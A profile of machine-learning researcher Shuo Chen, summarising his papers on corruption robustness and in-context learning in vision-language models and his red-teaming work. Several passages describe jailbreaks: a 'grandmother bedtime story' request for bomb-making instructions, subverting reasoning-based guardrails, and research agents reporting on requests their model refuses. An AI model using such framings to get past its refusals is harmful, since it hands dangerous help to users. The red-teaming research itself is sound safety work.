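# Shuo Chen: research on the robustness and safety of multimodal AI models

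## Shuo Chen's career, collaborators and field of research

Shuo Chen is a machine-learning researcher who began a doctorate at LMU Munich in 2023. He works on AI models that handle pictures as well as text. Most of his papers test how such models fail when photographs are blurred or questions are misspelt, when they must learn a task from example images, and when users try to get harmful answers out of them. On his homepage, Chen lists his interests as generative multimodal models and responsible AI.

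The page *Shuo Chen 0014* in the computer-science bibliography dblp lists at least fifteen researchers named Shuo Chen, including people at Microsoft Research, the Japanese institute RIKEN and TikTok. The one in Munich is number 14.

### Basic concepts

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a text, which lets it answer questions. A multimodal large language model also takes other kinds of input. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) include text, images, audio and video among the inputs in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. Chen's papers mostly concern the simpler case of models that take images and text and answer in text. Usually, a separate network called the image encoder turns the image into a series of numerical vectors, which the language model processes together with the words of the question. A flaw in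 the image can therefore spoil the answer even when the question is clear, and an attacker can manipulate either the image or the text. "Vision-language model" is a broader term that also covers earlier systems that processed images and text together.

Few users train such a model from scratch. Most take a pre-trained one and fit it to their task with an adaptation method, which often updates only a small share of the model's parameters.

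A model is robust if it keeps working when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Some changes occur without an attacker, and researchers imitate these with corruptions, which are deliberate degradations of the test input such as blur in an image or typing errors in a question. Attackers make other changes, computing them pixel by pixel to cause a mistake. Jia Fu, a doctoral student at the Swedish research institute RISE, writes in the institute's *We are making large AI models you can trust* that perturbations too small to notice can cause drastic errors in multimodal models.

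Relative robustness, a common measure of robustness to corruption, is the share of its normal score that a model keeps when its inputs are corrupted. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly on clean inputs and 60% on corrupted ones has a relative robustness of 60/80, or 0.75. A weaker model that drops from 40% to 36% has a relative robustness of 0.9, although it still gets far fewer answers right. The ratio helps compare models of different strength, but anyone choosing a model needs the actual scores too.

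In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the multimodal version, in which each example, or demonstration, consists of an image, a question and its answer. A user might show the model four photographs of machine parts, each labelled "pass" or "fail", and then a fifth without a label. To answer properly, the model has to work out from the photographs what separates the two groups. It could also ignore the photographs and copy the form of the earlier answers, and much of Chen's work on the subject is about telling these two cases apart.

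Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with making weapons. A jailbreak is an input designed to get the answer anyway, and it need not be technical. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a user who asked for bomb-making instructions as a bedtime story of the sort a grandmother used to tell. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the reply as a successful jailbreak. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and the rate can vary considerably depending on which is used.

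Red-teaming is the wider practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines it as using people or AI to explore a new system's risks in a structured way. A red team may use jailbreaks, but it can also look for faults unrelated to refusals.

### Education and posts

Chen studied information systems, with a minor in computer science, at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou from 2016 to 2020. He was a research intern at the AI company DMAI in 2019 and again in 2020, then moved to Munich for LMU's master's programme in data science, which he finished in February 2023. The early papers on his homepage cover a range of topics. One is about how social networks can reveal who owns cryptocurrency addresses, and another introduces ways to split a model's uncertainty into parts. Chen also contributed to a medical study of gene markers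 in colorectal cancer.

Chen began a doctorate at LMU and Siemens in the same year under Volker Tresp, who had also advised Chen's master's degree. Chen also belongs to two research networks, the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) and the Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI (relAI).

In November 2024 he started as an applied scientist intern at Amazon in Berlin. His homepage gives no end date, but the internship was probably over within a year. In October 2025, *Deep Research Brings Deeper Harm* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) listed his affiliations as LMU, Siemens, MCML and relAI, without Amazon.

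In the summer of 2025, OpenAI offered a $500,000 prize pool on the competition site Kaggle for new vulnerabilities in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose parameters anyone can download, as Weedon (2025) reports in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*. The contest drew over 5,900 participants, and Chen's team finished in the top 20 out of more than 600, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Their entry became the paper *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-based Safety Guardrails*.

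There is less evidence of Chen's position in 2026. dblp still gave his affiliation as LMU in January. The bibliographic database csauthors gives the same affiliation on its undated page *Shuo Chen*, which lists papers up to 2026. The publication list in MCML's *Research Group Volker Tresp*, with papers up to July 2026, includes several dissertations from the group. One from October 2025, listed under "H. Chen", is by Haokun Chen, a colleague who worked on federated learning (training a model on data that stays with its separate owners). None of these records shows a thesis, a defence or a new post for Shuo Chen. The latest dated affiliations in his papers are those of October 2025, and they may already be out of date, since a doctorate begun in 2023 could well end around now.

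### Regular co-authors

dblp lists seven papers since 2023 with Chen as first author. Tresp, Jindong Gu, Philip Torr and Zhen Han co-wrote all seven, and Bailan He co-wrote five. The papers seldom state who did what, so the division of labour has to be inferred from the order of names and each person's other work. In machine learning, the first author usually does most of the work and the last directs it.

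Tresp is a guest professor at LMU. According to MCML, his group has long worked on machine learning for relational data, especially temporal knowledge graphs, which store facts as dated links between people, places and things. More recently it has turned to language models and to models that combine several kinds of input. Chen's doctorate is part of this newer work, but he also has one paper from the older programme. In 2023 he was eighth of eleven authors on a benchmark for answering and forecasting questions with temporal knowledge graphs.

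Gu, at Oxford, seems to be Chen's closest scientific partner. He is second author of Chen's first robustness paper and last author of the other six titles, and Chen and colleagues list him and Chen as the two corresponding authors. Gu worked on robustness before Chen's doctorate began. His *Teaching* page lists a master's thesis on the robustness of vision transformers, a type of image-processing network, which he co-supervised in Munich in 2021. In 2022 he co-supervised another, on the safety of temporal knowledge graph models, with Han and Tresp. Gu thus worked with the Munich group before Chen did. He also led a 2023 survey of prompt engineering for vision-language models, with Chen as third of ten authors.

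Torr is a professor at Oxford, where he and Gu jointly supervised two master's theses on AI-generated content in 2023. Torr's specific contribution to Chen's papers is not documented.

Han's background is in knowledge graphs, and Tresp Lab's *Publications* lists his papers on forecasting with temporal knowledge graphs from 2020 onwards. He is second author on four of Chen's seven titles, which suggests he contributed substantially to them. By October 2025 he had moved to AWS AI, Amazon's cloud division, and a footnote in the deep-research paper states that the study was separate from his job there.

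Chen holds nearly the same position as He, whose page *Education* describes an "Industry PhD at Siemens AG" under Tresp since March 2023, with the same two affiliations, after a master's degree in statistics at LMU. He too had worked on temporal knowledge graphs before the joint papers on images and text.

Chen also works with students. Zonggen Li, who shares first authorship with Chen on the deep-research paper, did that work during a master's degree at the Technical University of Munich. On his homepage, Chen invites students to write to him about thesis projects.

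### Papers and venues

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. NeurIPS and ICLR cover the whole field, while ACL, EMNLP and COLM focus on language and WACV focuses on computer vision. Most of these conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme, usually with lighter review. ACL and EMNLP also have a companion series called Findings for papers that pass review but do not get a place in the main programme.

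Chen's newest paper is in that series. In *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a single-token prefix (a token is the unit of text a model reads, often a word or part of one) to try to stop models from refusing harmless questions that look dangerous. The proceedings entry gives no affiliations, but this is very probably the same Chen, since Wenqian Yu and Gu had both worked with the Munich Chen on an earlier safety paper.

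| Year | Paper | Venue | Chen's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* | NeurIPS, datasets and benchmarks track | first of 6 |
| 2024 | *Understanding and Improving In-Context Learning on Vision-language Models* | workshop at ICLR | first of 7 |
| 2024 | *Red Teaming GPT-4V* | workshop at ICLR | first of 8 |
| 2024 | *Stop Reasoning!* | COLM | third of 9 |
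| 2024 | *Visual Question Decomposition on Multimodal Large Language Models* | Findings of EMNLP | fourth of 8 |
| 2025 | *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* | WACV | first of 9 |
| 2025 | *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* | ACL | fifth of 9 |
| 2025 | *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* | COLM | first of 8 |
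| 2025 | *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* | EMNLP | third of 7 |
| 2025 | *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-based Safety Guardrails* | workshop at NeurIPS | first of 9 |
| 2025 | *Deep Research Brings Deeper Harm* | workshop at NeurIPS | first of 10, jointly with Li |
| 2026 | *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment* | Findings of ACL | second of 5 |

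The 2024 workshop paper on in-context learning is an earlier version of the WACV paper, so the two count as one project.

Chen's first-author papers on robustness and in-context learning appeared at main conferences, while the three jailbreak papers he led appeared at workshops. Those three cover GPT-4V (OpenAI's first GPT-4 model to accept images), the gpt-oss models and deep-research agents (systems that search the web and write reports). The attack papers accepted at main conferences have other first authors: Zefeng Wang for *Stop Reasoning!*, Tong Liu for the text-to-image jailbreak, and Fengyuan Liu for the study of groups of AI agents. Tresp Lab reports that the text-to-image jailbreak paper also won a best paper award at a 2025 workshop. Workshop papers can be sound, and workshops suit attack research because the target may be obsolete within a year. But fewer reviewers will have questioned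 the choice of judge or the size of the test set, so those details deserve a closer look in the three jailbreak papers Chen led.

Some of Chen's other joint papers are not about safety or robustness. He was the second of five authors on an EMNLP 2025 paper about a method for processing long videos more efficiently, and the fourth of six on a 2026 Findings paper about adapting mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of input through only some of their parts.

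### Talks and stated views

Chen (2025), in *Talks*, lists five talks, which follow the papers closely. In February 2024 he presented the in-context learning work at a workshop in Oberwolfach, and in September 2024 he gave a talk for PaperWeekly on the safety of multimodal models. He introduced trustworthy foundation models at a relAI summer school in July 2025 and presented the contest entry at a Kaggle workshop that October. The remaining talk, at Siemens Research in July 2025, has a title more ambitious than any of the papers, about developing multimodal in-context learning into "In-Context Reasoning for Artificial Fluid Intelligence". Psychologists use "fluid intelligence" to mean the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on stored knowledge, so the title suggests that Chen sees learning from examples as a step towards more general reasoning.

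None of the five titles refers to regulation, the pace of AI development or catastrophic risk. The recommendations in the papers are technical, and Chen shares them with his co-authors. For instance, Chen and colleagues recommend safety training designed for research agents, because they found that an agent may write a report on a request that its underlying model refuses when asked directly.

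## Robustness to damaged and manipulated inputs

Companies usually adapt pre-trained models to their own tasks using clean photographs and correctly spelt questions, but their customers send blurred pictures and make typing errors. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of its score a model keeps on such inputs, and whether this depends on the adaptation method. Chen and Gu are equal first authors.

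### What each adaptation method trains

Full fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the new task and lets every parameter change. This takes a lot of computing power for large models, so the other methods freeze the original parameters and train a much smaller set of parameters.

An adapter is a small network inserted into the model's layers, and training changes only this network. It compresses a layer's output vector to fewer dimensions, applies a non-linear function, expands the result back to the original size and adds it to the layer's output.

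LoRA (low-rank adaptation) learns a correction to the model's existing weight matrices. For a matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, the correction is a product **BA**, where **B** is a *d* × *r* matrix, **A** is an *r* × *k* matrix, and *r* is much smaller than *d* or *k*. If *d* and *k* are both 768 and *r* is 8, training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

A soft prompt is a set of trainable vectors placed before the vectors for the image and the question. These trainable vectors act like extra words in the prompt, but they need not match any real word. Adding them does not change the model's layers.

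The benchmark also includes two variants of the adapter: Compacter, which builds the adapter's matrices out of smaller ones, and Hyperformer, which uses one shared network to generate adapter weights for each task and layer. Several methods come in a "single" version, which all tasks share, and a "multiple" version, which has a separate module for each task. Counting these versions and an adapter that shares only half its layers across tasks, the benchmark covers 11 methods. The single soft prompt trains the fewest parameters, at 2%.

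### How the benchmark works

The two base models, CLIP-BART and CLIP-T5, combine an image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP with a small language model, BART or T5. Chen and Gu's team adapted them to four datasets. The tasks were answering questions about photographs (VQAv2 and GQA), judging whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true (NLVR2), and describing images (MSCOCO Caption).

The team damaged the test images in 20 ways, including noise, blur, artificial snow and JPEG compression. Nineteen of these have five levels of severity, and the last replaces the picture with a white rectangle, which makes 96 visual corruptions. The team also altered text in 35 ways, including typing errors, missing nouns, and translation into another language and back. Counting severity levels, these make 87 text corruptions. They apply to only three datasets because captioning has no question to corrupt.

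The measure is relative robustness:

relative robustness = 1 − (P_I − P_O) / P_I

Here P_I is the score on clean inputs and P_O the score on corrupted ones, so the formula simplifies to P_O / P_I. The paper's main results use the highest severity level and average over all image corruptions or all text corruptions.

### Which methods hold up best

On VQAv2 with corrupted text, a single adapter does better than full fine-tuning. Its score before corruption is slightly lower (65.35% against 66.75%), but it keeps 77.64% of that score, while full fine-tuning keeps 73.65%. Multiplying the two figures for each method gives about 50.7% of answers correct on corrupted text for the single adapter and 49.2% for full fine-tuning. The last column below gives the same product for other cases, all with CLIP-BART.

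| Test | Method | Clean score (%) | Share kept (%) | Corrupted score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, text | full fine-tuning | 66.75 | 73.65 | 49.2 |
| VQAv2, text | single adapter | 65.35 | 77.64 | 50.7 |
| VQAv2, images | full fine-tuning | 66.75 | 84.86 | 56.6 |
| VQAv2, images | single adapter | 65.35 | 85.76 | 56.0 |
| GQA, images | full fine-tuning | 55.04 | 89.20 | 49.1 |
| GQA, images | single adapter | 54.14 | 82.49 | 44.7 |
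| GQA, images | multiple LoRA | 52.05 | 91.15 | 47.4 |
| NLVR2, text | full fine-tuning | 73.01 | 87.06 | 63.6 |
| NLVR2, text | multiple adapters | 69.41 | 90.14 | 62.6 |

GQA is the main exception to the good results for single adapters. When images are damaged, the single adapter retains almost seven points less of its score than full fine-tuning does. Single LoRA and single Compacter do about as badly, while the versions with a separate module for each task do better. Chen and colleagues suggest that sharing a module with other datasets hurts results on GQA.

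Chen and Gu's team concludes that no method wins on every task and corruption, and the scores on corrupted inputs support this. Their other conclusion, that adapters are more robust than full fine-tuning, depends more on the choice of measure. Multiple LoRA keeps the largest share of its clean score on GQA with damaged images, yet full fine-tuning still gets more answers right. The same happens with multiple adapters on NLVR2. To avoid the most extreme cases, the team left out the ratios of models with very low clean scores, such as soft prompts, which reached only 44% to 47% on clean VQAv2 questions.

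The team also tested a more natural change of conditions, using questions that clinicians had asked about radiology images. All scores were low. Adapters did relatively well, while full fine-tuning did poorly with CLIP-BART but came second with CLIP-T5.

### More data and more parameters

Chen and Gu's team adapted the models on random subsets of the data, from 20% up to the full set. With more data, the models scored higher on clean inputs, but their relative robustness declined. Adding trainable parameters did not reliably improve relative robustness either, and on GQA it reduced it for the single adapter and the single Compacter.

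With more data, a model's score on damaged inputs can rise even as its relative robustness falls. Suppose extra data raises the clean score from 60% to 66% while relative robustness falls from 0.80 to 0.76. The score on damaged inputs still rises, from 48% to about 50%. In this example, it would fall only if relative robustness dropped below about 0.73. The paper plots clean scores and relative robustness for different amounts of data, but its main text doesn't give the corresponding scores on damaged inputs. The curves support the conclusion that extra data helps more on clean inputs than on damaged ones. The abstract's broader warning of "even lower robustness" holds only for relative robustness.

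The ratio of a model's score on corrupted inputs to its score on clean ones can improve while the model gets worse. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (Ryan, Ip and colleagues, 2026) built on Chen's published corruption code to test, on GQA, whether adding image captions to the training text makes newer models more robust. With ordinary training, the 4-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision scored 33.3% on clean inputs and lost almost nothing under image noise. When a quarter of the training examples had captions, its clean score fell to 28.6%. Its score under noise was 5% higher than that, at about 30%, but still lower than the score under noise with ordinary training.

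### Text damage and image damage

In the 2023 benchmark, text corruption lowered scores more than image corruption on all three datasets that had both. Typing errors were the most harmful text corruption, and zoom blur was the most harmful image corruption. Corrupting both inputs at once lowered scores further.

The comparison has a weakness. The two kinds of damage have no common scale, so level 5 blur and level 5 misspelling may not be equally severe. In one of Ryan and colleagues' examples, level 5 text corruption turns "The elephant is in front of what?" into "The elephan i nron oh?" Few people could answer that question, so a model's failure to answer it is little evidence that the model lacks robustness.

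Still, newer models can be sensitive to damaged text even when the question remains readable. In Ryan and colleagues' test, the 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision lost 23% of its GQA score at level 1, where the elephant question loses only two letters. The strongest image noise lowered its score by less than 6%. Averaged over all levels, the score fell by 55% with damaged text and 3% with noisy images.

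Noise is an easy test for current models. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models on 133 kinds and degrees of image damage. On MMBench, a test of general visual understanding, strong JPEG compression lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by about 0.3 percentage points. Strong upsampling, which resizes the picture and leaves interpolation errors, lowered one model's score by 34 points. How bad an image looks to a person is also a poor predictor of how much scores will drop. Across nine models, a mild glass-like blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while a severe change in brightness lowered them by 1.6. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, although part of that drop may not be a real failure, since turning a picture can change the right answer to a question about what is above or below.

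Saxena and colleagues suspect that the image encoders are the cause. Most encoders cut a picture into patches, and distortions that shift pixels may disrupt the patterns the encoder has learned, while changes in colour or brightness leave the layout intact. The experiments do not test this explanation directly.

A fairer comparison of text and images would measure the smallest change that makes a model fail. Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) came close to this in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, using a program that searched for small changes to the image, the text or both that stopped a model from locating an object. Across four recent open models, changing only the image was never significantly more effective than the alternatives. Changing both inputs worked about as often as changing only the text, and usually needed smaller edits to the text.

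The models differed a great deal, however. On pictures with a single object, image changes alone made Qwen3-VL fail in 5% of cases, and text changes did so in 94%. For InternVL3.5 the figures were 78% and 88%, though only 32 pictures qualified for that test. Both use language models from the same family, so the language component alone probably does not explain the gap. Weissl and colleagues also gave the task to people, who found the altered inputs clear enough to attempt in 60% to 76% of assessments, depending on the model under attack, and located the objects more accurately than the models did. The human judges often disagreed about which inputs were clear. The researchers also warn that image and text changes have no common unit of measurement.

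Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, found that two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also often failed after a shift of a few pixels or a harmless rewording, though both models are now old. The 2026 tests used open models of at most about 30 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the strongest commercial systems. For smaller open models, Chen and Gu's finding about text still seems broadly right, but the size of the gap depends on the model and the kind of damage.

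### Answering without the image

Unlike the other image corruptions, the white rectangle removes all visual information, so any remaining score must come from the question or from guessing. Captioning scores fell most, but on the other three datasets the adapted models generally kept more than half their score. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that language matters more than vision in these tasks, which would also explain why damaged text lowers scores more than damaged images do. In later work, Chen tests whether models also make little use of the images in demonstrations.

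Part of the result comes from how relative robustness is measured. NLVR2 statements are either true or false, so guessing gives a score of about 50%. A model with a clean score of 73% would therefore reach a relative robustness of 0.68 by guessing alone. VQAv2 also contains many yes-or-no questions, so keeping half the score is weaker evidence than it seems.

Newer models can also answer many questions without seeing the image, though how many depends on the test. In Saxena and colleagues' benchmark, nine models averaged about 88% on MMBench with the image and 41% without it. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test of university-level knowledge, they averaged 36% with the image and 24% without it, keeping two-thirds of their score. Random guessing on MMMU-Pro would give 10%, because each question has ten options.

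Saxena and colleagues use the blind score to correct the measure, dividing the loss from a corruption by the difference between the clean score and the score without an image. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scores 88.4% on clean MMBench images, 40.2% with no image and 62.1% after strong upsampling. By the corrected measure, it has lost 55% of what the image contributed, although its relative robustness of 0.70 looks tolerable. The correction works less well where images add little. On MMMU-Pro they add only 7 points for this model, so a difference of a few questions can change the result considerably.

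### Manipulated images and step-by-step reasoning

*Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024, with Chen as third author) examined whether multimodal large language models resist manipulated images better when they reason step by step before answering. In the three models tested, reasoning helped only slightly against existing attacks, and a new attack designed for models that reason was far more effective than the earlier ones.

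Those models are now several generations old, and today's models are trained specifically for long reasoning. Saxena and colleagues' results suggest that this training raises scores but doesn't make models lose less to damage, at least of the ordinary kind. The standard 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 35.2% on clean MMMU-Pro questions and lost about half a point on average across all image corruptions. The version trained to reason scored 50.0% and lost 3.8 points. It still answered many more of the damaged questions correctly, but its worst loss was 23 points, compared with 9 for the standard version.

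Changing the image encoder may offer more protection. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares encoders built to withstand manipulated images. The two strongest also performed better than earlier robust encoders under common corruptions, across captioning and two question-answering datasets.

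## Whether models learn from the images in their examples

In the robustness benchmark's white-rectangle test, the researchers removed the image that a question was about. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (2023), Chen, Han and colleagues similarly removed the images from the demonstrations, but kept the query (the new image and question that the model has to answer). If a model learns from the demonstration images, its score should fall without them.

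### Removing the example images

The team tested seven models from two open families, OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Three of the four datasets (VQAv2, GQA and MSCOCO captions) also appear in the robustness benchmark, and the fourth, OK-VQA, contains questions that need outside knowledge. Deleting the demonstration images or replacing them with blank white ones hardly changed the scores. Deleting the query image cut question-answering scores by up to half and captioning scores almost to zero.

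The 2023 paper shows these effects mainly in charts, but in 2025 Chen and colleagues gave exact figures for a newer model, Qwen2-VL. It answered 78.6% of VQAv2 questions correctly with no demonstrations, 78.7% with four demonstrations stripped of their images, and 79.1% with four complete ones. Complete demonstrations raised accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points, so their images could add almost nothing.

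Changing the demonstration text lowered scores far more, in line with the robustness results. Scores fell almost to zero when random words replaced the answers, and considerably when the questions no longer matched the answers. Replacing an answer with a wrong answer to the same question made little difference. If the question is "How many books are there?", a wrong number still shows that the answer should be a number. The demonstrations seem to have taught the models what kind of answer to give, but much less about how the answer depends on the picture.

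Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' design. In OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, a masked cross-attention layer lets each text token draw information only from the last image before it. The query's words can therefore draw directly on the query image, but information from the demonstration images reaches them only through the demonstration text. When the team masked the demonstration images, the vectors in the model's last layer stayed about 90% similar to the originals. Masking the query image changed them much more.

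Masked cross-attention cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen's team saw similar patterns in Qwen-VL, which doesn't use it. *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024) also found that example images can matter a great deal in IDEFICS, which does use it. Removing or shuffling the images typically lowered question-answering scores by only 1.2 to 1.5 points, much as Chen's team had found. In classification, however, examples without images were barely better than no examples. In captioning, the example captions raised the score by 31 points and the images added another 20, which conflicts with Chen's captioning result. A classification example has only a one- or two-word label beside its picture, so the picture carries most of the information. Masked cross-attention evidently lets some of the image information through when the task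 depends on it.

### Choosing examples with MMICES

RICES, an existing method that picks the examples whose images most resemble the query image, usually beats random choice, even though the example images themselves contribute little. When Chen and colleagues deleted the images from the examples RICES had picked, nearly all of the advantage remained. The benefit came from the text accompanying those images. For a photograph of a dinner table, for instance, RICES retrieves other photographs of meals, whose questions and answers are about food.

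Similar pictures can still come with unrelated questions. In one case the query asked which shop sold a pizza, while the retrieved examples asked about the pizza's type and shape. Choosing by question alone is no solution, since "What is in this picture?" fits any photograph, and on VQAv2 this method did worse than random choice. The team therefore combined the two criteria in MMICES (Mixed Modality In-Context Example Selection):

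1. An image encoder turns the query image into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for the question.
2. MMICES compares the image vector with those of a large collection of labelled examples and keeps the *K* most similar.
3. Among these *K* examples, it picks the *N* whose text is closest to the query's.
4. The *N* examples go into the prompt before the query, complete with images and answers.

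On OK-VQA, the 9-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo reached 45.5% with 8 examples from MMICES, against 42.97% with 32 random examples and 44.70% with 16 from RICES. (The paper's results table gives 45.61% for MMICES and 44.90% for RICES, but the ranking is the same.) With 32 examples each, the lead over RICES shrank to 0.6 points. On VQAv2, the same model did worse with MMICES than with RICES at every number of examples, although three other models did better. The method also needs a large labelled collection to search (the experiments used the datasets' training sets), so it cannot help a user who has only a few labelled images.

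### Copying and voting

Chen's team suggests that relevant examples help a model recall useful background knowledge. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for part of the gain, which is that similar examples often contain the right answer. In classification, IDEFICS with RICES examples did no better than a weighted vote among the examples' labels, which uses no language model. In question answering, IDEFICS repeated the last example's answer in 12% of cases, not counting yes-or-no answers. Both recall and copying could still happen without the example images, so Chen's test cannot distinguish between them.

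Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, took the examples from a different dataset than the test questions, but with the same type of task. A model that learns the task from its examples should still benefit from these. OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily with more examples from the same dataset, but it usually levelled off or fell with more from the other one. Some of the difference came from answer format, because the scoring rejected a correct two-word answer when the expected answer was one word.

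Huang's team then tested newer models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, and gave examples with worked explanations to the reasoning versions. On three reasoning benchmarks, the best result with examples beat the result without them in only 15 of 42 comparisons. On OK-VQA it did so in 10 of 12, but OK-VQA scoring depends on matching the wording of the answer, so these gains may again come largely from learning the format. Using examples from the same dataset made no consistent difference for these newer models.

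These results agree with Chen's finding that models often imitate superficial features of their examples. They are weaker evidence that models cannot learn from images, because nearly all the questions have a definite answer even without examples. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such questions make it hard to tell whether a model has learned anything.

### Tasks that need the example images

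Chen and colleagues built TrueMICL, a dataset of 860 samples across seven tasks in which the examples are meant to be essential. They kept the pictures simple, so that a wrong answer would more likely mean the model had failed to learn the rule than that it had misread the picture. The dataset's two first authors, Chen and Jianzhe Liu, had already worked together on *Visual Question Decomposition on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), about breaking a question on an image into simpler ones.

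In the Outlier Detection task, each picture contains coloured shapes, and the answer is the colour of the odd one out. Chen and colleagues show two demonstrations with the answers "green" and "black", followed by a query whose answer is "red". The example answers alone indicate only that the response should be a colour, so the model needs the example pictures to infer the rule and apply it to the query.

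Qwen2-VL scored 41.3% on this task without demonstrations, 46.3% with the text of four demonstrations, and 86.7% with their images as well. The images added 40 points before the team had changed the model. This considerably narrows the 2023 conclusion, because at least one later model does learn from example images when the task requires it, and standard question-answering datasets seldom require it. Idefics3, a weaker model, gained only 7 points from the images.

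Not every task meets the dataset's own standard. Qwen2-VL solved 88% of the Sudoku puzzles without any demonstrations, and GPT-4o solved 94%.

### How DARA shifts attention

The paper's remedy, DARA (Dynamic Attention Reallocation), changes how much the model draws on images. In an attention layer, token *i* has a score *s*<sub>ij</sub> for every token *j* it can draw on, and a function called softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. DARA multiplies the scores of image tokens by a learned factor *f* before this step:

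weight of token *j* = exp(*f*<sub>j</sub> *s*<sub>ij</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*f*<sub>k</sub> *s*<sub>ik</sub>)

For text tokens, *f* stays at 1. Suppose an image token has a score of 1 and a text token a score of 2. Their weights are 27% and 73%, and a factor of 1.3 raises the image token's weight to 33%. (If the image token's score were negative, the same factor would lower its weight.)

DARA works only in the first layer of the language model. Each attention head, one of several attention calculations that run in parallel, has its own factor for each image. With 32 heads, four demonstration images and a query image, that makes 32 × 5 = 160 trainable numbers. They all start at 1, and the team trains them on a small set of labelled examples while the rest of the model stays frozen. Because it needs this short round of training first, DARA is not pure in-context learning. In one comparison,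 the share of attention on image tokens rose from 28% to 46.7%.

The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, that Chen and colleagues measured over the seven TrueMICL tasks. All columns except the first use four demonstrations. "Small LoRA" is a version of LoRA that the team reduced to a few thousand parameters in the first layer.

| Model | No examples | Text only | Text and images | Small LoRA | DARA |
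|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 36.4 | 41.0 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 83.0 |
| Idefics3 | 26.0 | 29.1 | 42.0 | 45.4 | 48.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 23.0 | 27.9 | 44.6 | 48.7 | 52.8 |

DARA adds 5 to 8 points over ordinary demonstrations. Much of this gain comes from Character Classification, where the model matches film characters to invented names and the test has only 50 questions. Without that task, the average gains are about 4 points for Qwen2-VL and Idefics3 and about 5 for Phi-3.5-Vision. DARA made almost no difference on standard datasets such as VQAv2, as expected if those datasets do not depend on the example images.

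DARA's main advantage is that it has far fewer trainable parameters than full LoRA, which has millions. Full LoRA scored higher on a task about inferring arithmetic operators, with 93.3% against DARA's 72.7% on Qwen2-VL and 65.3% against 17.3% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Adding DARA to full LoRA usually gained another point or two. DARA factors trained on one task generally also raised scores on other tasks, by up to 4.7 points, so DARA probably does more than fit the model to its training task.

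More recently, *Watch and Learn* (2026) found that DARA left Qwen3-VL-8B's average score unchanged at 62.3% across TrueMICL tasks and other tests of learning from images. The paper appears to have trained DARA on one general dataset, while Chen's team trained it for each task, which may explain some of the difference from the earlier results. The same paper more than doubled another model's TrueMICL accuracy by adding examples without textual shortcuts to its training data. Adding an equal amount of ordinary multi-image conversation did not produce this improvement. Too little training on such examples may be as much of a problem as misplaced attention. Adjusting attention can still help. *Make LVLMs Focus* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent gains on four models from a training-free method that strengthens attention to important image tokens.

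TrueMICL is becoming easier for models. GPT-4o already scored 99% on Outlier Detection with four demonstrations, and *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) dropped the tasks that a 3-billion-parameter model handled well, leaving only three of the seven. One of the three is Clock Math, in which the model must do a calculation with the two numbers that a clock's hands point to. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged only about 13% on it in *Watch and Learn*.

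### Where the process breaks down

Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, wrote a text version of the outlier task and compared it with the picture version. Without examples, each model's scores on the two versions differed by no more than seven points. With four examples, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 88.4% on the text version and 63.6% on the picture version, while the gap for the 32-billion-parameter model was about 4 points.

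Wang and Li then traced attention through the layers. In the middle layers, attention from the answer in each demonstration went mainly to the correct odd item in its picture, even when the model later got the query wrong. Forcing the model to spread its attention evenly over the images cut accuracy from 69% to 45%, about the level without examples. This suggests that models do not simply neglect example images.

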